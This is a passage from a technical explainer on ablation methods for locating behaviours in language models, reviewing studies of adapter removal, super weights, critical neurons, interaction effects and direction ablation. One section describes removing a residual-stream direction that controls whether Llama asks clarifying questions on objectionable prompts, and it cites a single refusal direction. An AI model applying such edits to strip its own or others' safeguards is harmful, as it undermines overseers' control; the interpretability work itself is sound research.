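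Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage under zero ablation on this task was therefore caused by the zeros themselves. Li and Janson also ranked the components by counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation was the closest to this one, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

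However, a component may store a behaviour in its constant contribution. Suppose fine-tuning makes a feed-forward layer add the same vector on every prompt, and this vector makes the model give bad medical advice. The layer's mean output in the fine-tuned model includes the vector, so mean ablation leaves it in place and the bad advice continues. Optimal ablation will tend to keep it too, because it uses the constant that best preserves the fine-tuned model's predictions. Zero ablation removes the vector, along with everything else the layer writes.

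### Changing the weights

An experimenter can also change the weights, which affects every prompt and every token position at once. In a gated layer without bias terms, zeroing any one of the three projections has the same effect as zeroing the whole layer's output, so it cannot distinguish their individual roles.

Reverting a matrix restores its weights from before fine-tuning, which makes general damage less likely. The other components keep their new weights, so the reverted matrix still receives inputs changed by the fine-tuning of earlier components. The same is true of removing a LoRA adapter.

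| Intervention | What takes the component's place | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the behaviour need any output from here? |
| Mean ablation | Average output | Does it need the output to vary with the prompt? |
| Resample ablation | Output from a random other prompt | Does it need the output to fit this prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | Least damaging constant | How much does the loss of information about the prompt cost? |
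| Zeroing a projection | Zeros, which silence the whole layer | Does the behaviour need this layer? |
| Reverting a matrix | Its weights before fine-tuning | Does it need what fine-tuning changed here? |
| Removing an adapter | The frozen original matrix | Does it need this adapter, given the others? |

### Removing adapters from a reasoning model

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) tested adapter removal on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, using a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. Four of the seven matrices are in the attention block and three are in the feed-forward block. The 448 adapters together had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 23%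 to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. Across three benchmarks, the adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

The researchers then removed adapters one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing adapters from the middle-to-late layers changed the output most, particularly layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Feed-forward adapters had a much larger effect than attention adapters, and gate adapters had the largest effect on average. KL divergence counts every change in the output, including a switch between two equally good phrasings, so this ranking doesn't directly show which adapters improved the reasoning.

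A second test used benchmark scores. Removing all 256 attention adapters lowered the model's scores, but they stayed above the original model's. Removing all 192 feed-forward adapters left the model with poor scores on all three benchmarks, including one below the original model's.

With the feed-forward adapters removed, the model scored lower than the original. Losing everything it had learned would only have returned it to the original's score, so the attention adapters, which were trained alongside the feed-forward adapters, apparently did harm without them. The size of the drop therefore overstates how much of the reasoning gain the feed-forward adapters held by themselves. It is clearer that most of the model's improvement depended on them.

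### How few parts of an adapter matter

An adapter of rank $r$ can write along at most $r$ independent directions. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) split each trained adapter into such directions, removed them one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 1,024 examples per task, and averaged results over two training runs.

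In the Qwen model, adapters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32.4% to 61.3%. Removing a single direction in layer 30 lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, about half the gain. In the Llama model, adapters raised accuracy from 48.4% to 61.9%, and removing the most important single direction lowered it by only 0.8 points.

Sato and colleagues also ranked the directions across all adapters and kept only the top 32. The Qwen model then scored 55.3% on GSM8K, against 32.0% with 32 directions chosen at random, no better than the untrained model. The gap was far smaller in some other cases. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 43.8% with the top directions and 42.0% with random ones. The claim that a few directions account for most of the behaviour holds much better for Qwen than for Llama.

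The locations of those directions are also hard to interpret. Sato and colleagues report that the strongest ones cluster in late layers, in the attention query and output projections and the down projection. But they had put adapters only on those three types of matrix, and only in the last four of their target layers, so they could not have found an important gate adapter or early layer. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the larger effect of gate adapters in the Qwen-2.5-32B study.

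The same space of possible outputs can be described with many sets of axes, so the directions are not a fixed set of parts either. When Sato and colleagues rotated the axes, the results were mixed. They conclude that the concentration of the effect is stable but that no one set of directions is privileged.

In a separate test on GSM8K, they split the Qwen model's trained adapters into the part that lay in a space learned earlier in training and the remainder. Accuracy was 53.1% with only the first part and 29.3% with only the remainder. Removing a random space with the same number of directions left accuracy at 61.7%, but that space contained only 0.6% of the adapters' output by squared size, compared with 95.9% for the learned space, so removing it would be expected to do little damage.

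### Weights and neurons that the whole model needs

Large models often still work after losing one component, but there are extreme exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing a single weight in Llama-7B, in the down projection of layer 2, made it write gibberish. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

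Yu and colleagues call such numbers super weights and found at most six in any model they examined. All were in down projections and most were in early layers, although one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24. In a super weight's layer, the product of the gate and up outputs is unusually large for one neuron. The super weight amplifies this product and adds a very large value to one channel of the residual stream, where it persists through the later layers. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced this value by 75%. When they restored the value but not the weight, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

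Removing the super weight also changed the model's predictions. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The model shifted towards common function words on all kinds of text. Across 500 prompts, the probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues identify super weights by the activations they produce, not by their own size.

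Similar collapses can require removing several units at once. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until the model collapsed. The resulting sets contained 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in the down projections of the first and last few layers. Qin and colleagues count units in each projection separately, so one of their neurons is not the full set of gate, up and down vectors described earlier.

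Masking seven such neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reduced its score to zero on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and instruction following. The masked model printed a row of backslashes when asked for the capital of France.

The gate and up projections were much less fragile. When Qin and colleagues masked the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons there in three small models, perplexity rose from 18 to 43 in a Qwen model, from 18 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. They describe this damage as mild, and it is mild compared with the rise to 386,563 after masking four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. But an increase from 13 to 498 is about 37-fold, well over the threshold they used to define a critical set. The models did not collapse completely, and damaging them took far more neurons than in the down projections.

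The critical neurons may partly reflect the same enormous activations that super weights produce, since both cluster in down projections. Qin and colleagues consider them distinct. They repeated the masking at three levels of numerical precision, got almost the same perplexities, and concluded that the neurons are not merely outliers in scale. The test rules out rounding errors as the cause of the collapse, but it doesn't show that the activations are of ordinary size.

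### Why a collapse does not locate a behaviour

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives bad medical advice, and zeroing one super weight stops it. That weight is necessary for the bad advice, but also for good advice, arithmetic and naming capitals, because without it the model can't write sentences. Anyone using the same experiment to locate a different behaviour would therefore arrive at the same weight.

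These components also predate the behaviours that fine-tuning adds. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in two instruction-tuned models as in their original versions. Qin and colleagues found that masking the same neurons broke both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B. If a model needed a component just as much before it learned to give bad advice, that component cannot explain the bad advice. A better test would be to revert the component's weights to their values from before fine-tuning.

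A collapse also doesn't show where to make changes, because a part of the network can be vital to the model and still be a poor place to teach it something. Subramanian and colleagues trained only selected weights in OLMo-1B, which started at 60.7% accuracy on a four-option science test. They took the model's largest weights as candidates for super weights. Training 4,096 of these reduced accuracy to 26.3%, close to random guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same down projections raised it to 64.2%.

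After a collapse, a model can score zero because it has stopped answering, whether or not it has lost the relevant knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, random guessing would get some answers right. The collapsed 70-billion-parameter models in Qin and colleagues' tests got none, because the scoring accepted only answers in one exact wording and the models never produced it.

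### Removing the wrong thing

Sometimes an ablation doesn't remove the component it is supposed to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while checking existing code for GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in this model has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Written as a sum over heads, with $W_O^{(h)}$ as the block of columns that reads head $h$, this is

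$$\mathrm{Attn}=\sum_{h=1}^{12}W_O^{(h)}z_h.$$

Setting $z_3$ to zero removes only the third term. The faulty code instead zeroed the third group of 64 numbers in the layer's output, after the multiplication. Every head contributes to every number in that output, so the code removed a slice of each of the 12 heads' contributions and left most of head 3's intact.

To see how much this mattered, Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model read four random words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. The effects of the two versions across all 144 heads were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Both versions ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking. The same thing happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. Before any experiment, Huang's code checks that the ablation zeroes one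 head's numbers and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Controls

The rest of Huang's audit, a single-author study of two small, old models, shows how much the conclusion depends on the controls. One requirement is that the score can change when a component is removed. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a set of addition problems. Accuracy on addition could not fall further, and accuracy on copying could stay the same despite a large loss of confidence, as long as the right word remained the most likely. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

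Accuracy can also hide changes when it is in the middle of its range. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, removing the strongest direction from the Llama adapters for MathQA lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a net loss of about 8 of 256 questions. An average of 48.5 answers flipped, but gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others.

When an experimenter ranks 144 heads and picks the top five, some will be there partly by luck. To guard against this, Huang chose the heads on 100 prompts and measured their effect on another 100 held-out prompts. The rankings from the two sets agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to cutting its probability by about a third.

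To judge whether 0.412 is large, Huang removed 1,000 random groups of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029. Because early layers may be more sensitive in general, Huang also tested 1,000 random groups with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five. Their average effect was 0.051. None of the random groups had as large an effect as the original five heads. A good comparison group should also match the size of what the experimenter removes, as Sato and colleagues' random space shows.

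Testing an unrelated task helps show whether the effect is specific to the behaviour. Removing the five heads also hurt addition. The damage to copying was greater by 0.139, but 7.8% of random groups showed a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random groups matched or exceeded it. In GPT-2 small, the heads clearly affect copying, but the evidence doesn't show that they affect it more than other abilities. In DistilGPT2, the corresponding difference was clear. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from spoofing.

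The unrelated task is useful only if the model scores above zero on it before the ablation. If the model starts at zero, as GPT-2 small did when addition was scored by accuracy, its score will stay there whatever the experimenter removes, and the ablation will look specific even if it damages everything.

Researchers should also read some of the text that the ablated model writes. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The test takes the model's answer to be whichever of the four options it assigns the highest probability, so a model can do fairly well on it while being unable to write. Experiments that read only the logits for two answers have the same limitation. If an ablation removes a preference for "Sydney" over "Canberra",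 the model may now give the correct answer, or it may produce something unrelated to either, such as backslashes.

### What a null result permits

Earlier work also found that models tolerate single removals. Huang cites *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) for the result that many attention heads can be removed after training without hurting overall performance, but adds that a removable head may still do something specific to a task.

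If an ablation passes the checks above and the behaviour does not change, the experimenter can conclude that the behaviour, on prompts like those tested, does not depend on this component while the rest of the network is intact. This result rules out only effects large enough for the experiment to detect. If an ablation changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Measuring the logit margin can reveal smaller effects.

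How much more we can conclude depends on the type of ablation. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation on the same prompts and by the same measure. So if zero ablation does almost no damage, the information in the component's output cannot matter much either. The reverse does not hold. If mean ablation does almost no damage, the behaviour may still need the component's constant part, as in the example with outputs of 9 and 11. When ablation does cause damage, the result is weaker evidence if the substitute is crude, because much of the damage may be spoofing.

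A null result from reversion shows even less, only that the behaviour does not need the changes fine-tuning made to this matrix, as long as all the other changes remain. The behaviour may still depend on the matrix's original weights.

None of these tests rules out that the component carries something relevant to the behaviour. When Qin and colleagues masked the four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, perplexity never rose above 13.7, from a baseline of 13.5, so each neuron looked dispensable. But when they masked all four together, the model could no longer produce language.

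## Removing several components, or a direction they share

Suppose five layers each add 1.0 to the logit margin for some behaviour, and the model shows the behaviour as long as they add more than 2.5 in total. Removing one layer leaves 4.0 and removing two leaves 3.0, so the behaviour survives. Removing a third leaves 2.0, and the behaviour stops. An experimenter who removed only one layer at a time, and recorded only whether the behaviour occurred, would conclude that none of the layers mattered.

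If removing any three of five layers ends a behaviour, the third layer removed has no special role, because the experimenter could have removed the layers in a different order. Testing every combination is impractical in a large model. A model with 64 layers has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples of layers, and even more combinations of heads or neurons. Researchers therefore tend to rank components using a measurement that takes less compute, then remove the top few together and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size.

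### Spread, redundancy and compensation

The five layers produce the behaviour together, and none of them could produce it alone. This differs from redundancy, where either of two components is enough, and from compensation, where a second component takes over only when the first is missing.

The table gives an invented example of each, both with a threshold of 2.5. In the redundant case, components A and B each write 3.0, and a later neuron passes on only the larger value. In the compensating case, A writes 3.0 and B writes nothing, but if A is missing, B writes 2.8.

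| Measurement | Spread over five layers | Redundancy | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with everything intact | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Without A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Without B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Without A and B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is A enough alone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| B's own output when A is missing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises from 0 to 2.8 |

Installing A alone in a model that lacks the behaviour distinguishes spread from the other two cases. To detect compensation, the experimenter has to either record B's output after removing A or hold B at its normal output while removing A. With B held at zero, removing A has the full effect of 3.0 instead of 0.2.

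Redundancy doesn't always mask the effect of removing one component this completely. In the earlier "Sydney" example, layers 10 and 12 both wrote directly to the residual stream, so reverting one of them lowered the margin from 8 to 2.

### The interaction term

An interaction term measures how far two removals fail to add up. Let $m$ be the margin in the intact model and $m_{-A}$ the margin without A. Then

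$$E_A=m_{-A}-m,\qquad I_{AB}=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B,$$

where $E_{AB}$ is the effect of removing both. For two of the five layers, $I_{AB}=-2+1+1=0$, so the effects simply add. In the redundant case it is −3.0, because each removal alone costs nothing and the two together cost 3.0. In the compensating case it is −2.8. A clearly negative term therefore points to redundancy or compensation, without showing which.

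The term can also be positive. Suppose A produces a signal that B turns into the answer, and removing either one lowers the score by 3.0. Removing both also lowers it by 3.0, because neither contributes without the other, so $I_{AB}=-3+3+3=3$.

These calculations must use the margin, because a threshold alone can make layers appear to interact. Suppose the threshold in the five-layer example were 3.5 instead of 2.5. Removing any one layer would then leave the behaviour intact and removing any two would end it, which would look like redundancy even though the layers' contributions still add up exactly.

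For three components, the corresponding term is

$$I_{ABC}=E_{ABC}-E_{AB}-E_{AC}-E_{BC}+E_A+E_B+E_C.$$

If there are three redundant copies, removing any one or two of them has no effect, so all the pairwise terms are zero. Only removing all three shows that the copies matter.

### From one head to five layers

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, removed larger and larger groups of components to study one kind of mistake, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation and then does the remaining arithmetic correctly. They collected 1,528 such errors from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that require integration by parts.

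For each error, Agarwal and colleagues fed the model its own solution up to the wrong sign and measured the logit margin of the sign it had written over the other sign. The model writes the other sign when this margin falls below zero. A few late feed-forward layers made most of the direct contribution to the margin, except in Phi-4, where it was spread across about 15 layers. They chose their ablation targets on one batch of problems and tested them on a second.

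There were three levels of removal. The first disabled one attention head at the position of the sign, usually by zeroing it. The second removed only the part of one feed-forward layer's output that lay along a "sign direction", which is the difference between the unembedding vectors for minus and plus, adjusted for the model's final rescaling step. The third did the same to five layers at once, and the result was compared with 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows the average change in the lead, in logits.

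| Model and task | Strongest single head | Strongest single layer | Chosen layers together | Average of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Llama, determinants | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi, determinants | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
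| Gemma, integrals | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Llama, integrals | Not run | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Mistral, integrals | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Phi, integrals | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Qwen, integrals | −0.12 | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 |

(The head values for Phi, and for Qwen on integrals, come from the first batch.)

Removing any single head in the table lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits, and outside Llama, removing any single layer lowered it by at most 0.63. Removing the chosen layers together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, more than removing any of the 40 random sets did on average. The result for Qwen on integrals is based on only 26 errors, and Agarwal and colleagues treat it as descriptive.

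A large fall in the lead did not always change the sign. For Llama on integrals, the lead fell from 14.61 to 7.52, but only 1 of 21 signs changed. On determinants, Llama's lead fell by less, and 41 of 192 signs changed, compared with an average of 11.5 for the random sets.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between the effects of single and joint removal to redundancy, with the remaining layers compensating for a missing one. Most of their figures are equally consistent with the layers' separate effects simply adding up. For Llama on integrals, removing the two strongest layers separately lowered the lead by 3.46 and 2.62. Those two effects sum to 6.08 before the other three layers are counted, and removing all five together lowered the lead by 7.09.

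For Qwen on determinants, removing five layers together lowered the lead by 2.52 logits, more than the sum of their separate effects. The two strongest layers lowered it by 0.46 and 0.42 on their own, and none of the other three can exceed 0.42, so the separate effects add up to at most 2.14. At least 0.38 logits must come from interaction between the layers, though that is a small part of the total.

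### Two exceptions

Gemma's attention heads are the first exception to the limit of 0.46. On the first batch of integrals, zeroing one head lowered the lead by 1.01 logits, and zeroing another raised it by 1.36. Both heads contribute almost nothing directly to the two signs, so they must act through later components.

Agarwal and colleagues then zeroed all the Gemma heads they had labelled as pushing towards the written sign. On the first batch, the lead fell by 1.64 logits, compared with 2.86 for the feed-forward layers. They conclude that the heads relay some of the signal but do not carry it. The evidence for this is thin, because the drops were nearly equal on the second batch, at 0.80 for the heads and 0.91 for the layers.

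Phi is the other exception. Removing its chosen layers together had almost no effect, and on determinants, removing the random sets did far more damage than removing the chosen one. Agarwal and colleagues then ablated up to 15 of the layers with the largest direct contributions. This lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits, from a median of 17.8, and raised the lead on integrals by 2.23.

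Agarwal and colleagues got a large effect on Phi when they removed the sign direction from the chosen feed-forward layers and also zeroed the attention that amplified the sign. The lead fell by 6.70 logits on determinants and 7.11 on integrals. No sign changed, because the leads had averaged 19.5 and 22.0. The contrast with the feed-forward removals suggests that attention accounts for much of this drop. One of Phi's attention heads also had a larger direct contribution than any feed-forward layer. The study did not remove the heads as a group while leaving the feed-forward layers intact, so it doesn't show how much the heads contribute by themselves.

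### Finding the layers did not predict control over them

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether they could change the sign by pushing harder on the same direction. If $h$ is a layer's output and $\hat d$ the sign direction with length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this removes the layer's contribution along $\hat d$. At $\alpha=3$ it reverses the contribution and doubles its size, so it is no longer an ablation.

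The results at $\alpha=3$ varied widely between models. Among errors where the model had wrongly written a minus, the sign changed in 69 of 91 cases for Mistral on integrals and 21 of 26 for Llama. In Phi it changed in only 4 of 108 cases on integrals and 6 of 173 on determinants. A random direction of the same size changed the sign in 1 of 923 cases across all models. Yet Phi's errors were the most clearly located by the study's measure, since the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integral errors. Before scoring the second batch, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that Phi would resist the intervention.

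Mistral shows the opposite combination. Removing its chosen layers lowered the lead by only about 0.3 logits, but pushing along the sign direction changed more signs than in any other model. Pushing along a direction can therefore be effective even when the model barely depends on what the chosen layers write there.

In Llama, the same push broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs. It removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong, so the direction did not represent error either. An experimenter who tested only the errors might have mistaken the push for a repair.

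### Shrinking effects in a model of cells

In some networks, each further removal does less damage than the one before. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found this pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells instead of text. The experiment removed features found by sparse autoencoders, not weights or whole layers. Each of the eight groups tested had three features with the same or related biological labels, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11.

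Kendiukhov measured how much each removal changed other features in layer 17, using a standardised effect size $d$. The redundancy ratio compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

$$R_{ABC}=\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}.$$

The ratio of the combined effect to the sum of the separate effects averaged 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological pathway. A ratio of 1 would mean that the effects add up. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1.0, removing two would have an effect of about 1.48 and removing three about 1.77, so the second removal would add 0.48 and the third 0.29. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 7 were larger.

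Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy. But if the features were backup copies of each other, removing one would do little, and removing all three would do more than the sum of the single removals. Geneformer's pattern looks more like the chain in which A feeds B. The three features sit in different layers, so the one in layer 0 may act partly through the others, in which case removing all three would break much of the same pathway repeatedly. They may also carry overlapping information. Eight groups of features in a model of cells give little guidance about how often this happens in language models.

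### A joint removal can leave another rule running

When a removal ends a behaviour, the model may start following a different rule instead of losing the ability. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses this for a network that must choose between two procedures. The network receives three pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows that symbol itself or a coded version that the network must decode first.

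The theory describes the choice with a single score. The network takes the symbol at face value if the score is positive and decodes it if the score is negative. Suppose the score is 4 on a plain prompt and −2 on the matching coded one. A shared part contributes 1 to both, and a group of components contributes 3 on the plain prompt and −3 on the coded one. Removing the group leaves a score of 1 on both prompts. The network now takes every symbol at face value, so it still answers plain prompts correctly but fails to decode the symbols in coded ones.

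More generally, let $g_A$ be the score on the plain prompt and $g_B$ the score on the coded one, both before the removal. After the removal, both scores equal $(g_A+g_B)/2$ if and only if the removed contributions sum to zero across the two prompts and account for the whole difference between $g_A$ and $g_B$. The sign of this midpoint determines which rule the model then follows on both prompts.

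The paper tests the theory on five small four-layer transformers. It removes directions from the output weights of selected heads and feed-forward layers. The most striking result came from one of the five networks:

| Removed | Plain prompts | Coded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in one attention head | 93% wrongly decoded | 96.3% correct |
| The same direction, and directions in the same layer's feed-forward layer | 99.7% correct | 97.7% wrongly taken at face value |

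Removing the feed-forward directions as well as the head's direction switched the network from always decoding to never decoding, rather than deepening the damage. An experimenter who tested only plain prompts would see the behaviour disappear when the head's direction was removed and return when the feed-forward directions were removed too. In two of the other networks, no tested removal caused either mistake on more than half of the prompts, so ablation does not always make a network fail consistently in one way.

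According to the simple theory, this reversal should not happen, because any two removals that meet both conditions leave the same rule in place. In this case, the larger removal failed the condition that contributions cancel. The theory also ignores an interaction that real networks have, since a feed-forward layer reads the output of the heads in its own layer. If $r$ is the stream it normally reads and $\eta$ is the part that the head no longer writes, the feed-forward output changes by

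$$g(r-\eta)-g(r),$$

where $g$ stands for the rescaling step followed by the feed-forward layer. If the experimenter removes only directions from the feed-forward layer's output, $\eta$ is zero and this interaction disappears.

The simple theory tended to predict the edited network less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between interaction size and accuracy over 39 removals in the five networks. A cutoff that separated success from failure in the first 14 removals did not hold in the other 25. The paper's condition for guaranteeing a collapse held in only 10% of the cases examined, while the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5%. The theory helps explain surprising results, but it can't yet reliably predict which removals will produce them.

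### Why patching and ablation can disagree

The same theory explains how activation patching can make a component look important when ablation makes it look unnecessary. Suppose a component contributes $c_A$ to the score on prompt A and $c_B$ on prompt B. Patching its activation from A into B changes B's score by $c_A-c_B$, while ablating it on B changes the score by $-c_B$. If $c_B$ is near zero and $c_A$ is large, patching has a large effect and ablation has almost none.

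Two components might each contribute 1 to a score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, with nothing else affecting the score. The scores are then 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score by 1.5, to 0.5, and changes the decision. Ablating either one on B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the decision stays the same even though the other component has not compensated.

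The paper found a similar disagreement in another small network trained on the task with coded symbols. Patching the output of the first feed-forward layer changed the answer in 85% of cases. With the corresponding directions removed from the layer's weights instead, the network still answered 57% of prompts in the affected format correctly. Nearly all of its errors came from following the other rule.

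### Removing a direction from the whole stream

If many components write along the same direction in the residual stream, an experimenter can remove the direction without knowing which components they are. Let $h$ be the stream at some position and $\hat v$ the direction, with length 1. Direction ablation replaces $h$ with

$$h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The product $h\cdot\hat v$ measures how far the stream $h$ extends along $\hat v$. Subtracting that much of $\hat v$ from $h$ removes the part along $\hat v$ and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $\hat v=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$.

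Removing $\hat v$ at one layer is usually not enough, because later layers can write along it again. In the five-layer example, suppose all the layers write along $\hat v$ and the experimenter removes it just after the second layer. The remaining three layers still add 3.0, and the behaviour survives. Experimenters therefore apply the projection at every layer. To make the removal permanent, they can instead change the weights, replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $(I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})W$.

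Jalal-Kamali (2026) used the method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. The prompts asked for writing with a mildly objectionable slant, such as a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 prompts, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering, which Jalal-Kamali calls derailing.

To find a direction, Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at layer 40 just before the model began its reply. The direction was the average activation on prompts where the model derailed minus the average on the others. Jalal-Kamali computed it from 50 prompts, removed it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. A panel of language models classified the replies.

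| Derailed answers, out of 50 | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half tested | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half tested | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The two halves of the data produced similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82. Removing the random direction changed the wording of most replies, but this was a weak control for the amount removed. The residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average 1/8,192 of the stream's squared length. The fitted direction probably contains much more.

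Adding the direction at layer 40 also changed the derailing rate, which rose from 40% to 86% at the strongest positive setting and fell to zero at the strongest negative one. At those settings, the added vector was about as long as the stream vector, so the test shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that normal variation along it has as large an effect. Arditi and colleagues had earlier reported a single direction that affects whether chat models refuse requests.

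Some derailed answers remained after the ablation, 9 in one half and 5 in the other, so other directions may contribute. The experiment also doesn't identify the weights responsible, because any attention head or feed-forward layer could write along the direction, and ablating the direction also removes input to components that only read it.

The same difference between single units and what they share appears in a language model with 125 million parameters that Oskin (2026) trained for *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Some hidden units in its feed-forward layers compute logical combinations of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, with values between 0 and 1. Each of these units outputs either $A\cdot B$ ("A and B") or $A\cdot(1-B)$ ("A but not B"). Oskin reports that the units with a readable meaning are individually redundant, although the model uses the features they track. The model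 is small and has a modified design, so standard gated layers may behave differently.

### Training a removal

Instead of choosing a direction in advance, an experimenter can train a change that removes an ability. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, do this with LoRA adapters of rank 2 on all four attention matrices and all three feed-forward projections in every layer. For a prompt $x$ with a correct answer $y^+$ and an incorrect answer $y^-$, training shrinks the gap

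$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

towards zero. For example, the model should become as likely to translate "hello" into French as "adios" as it is to answer "bonjour". For grammar, the method compares the average log-probability per token in a correct and an incorrect sentence. Other terms in the training objective keep the changes small and sparse and preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

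Fu and colleagues argue that removing whole components is too crude, because one component can serve several abilities and one ability can depend on many components. They report that their method, SCALPEL, removes the target abilities while preserving general ones, and that different abilities have different patterns across layers. They conclude that abilities have a low-rank structure.

The method shows only that a low-rank change can suppress an ability. The limit of rank 2 applies to each matrix separately, so a 32-layer model with seven matrices per layer could change along as many as 448 directions. The trained change could also act somewhere other than where the ability normally arises and outweigh the original contributions, as the edit to layer 20 did in the "Sydney" example.

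The objective also measures only the balance between chosen answers. A model that is equally likely to produce "bonjour" and "adios" may still be able to identify the French word when the prompt has a different form. To claim that the ability is gone, an experimenter would need to test other kinds of prompt and ideally check how quickly the ability returns with a little retraining.

### Directions the model does not normally use

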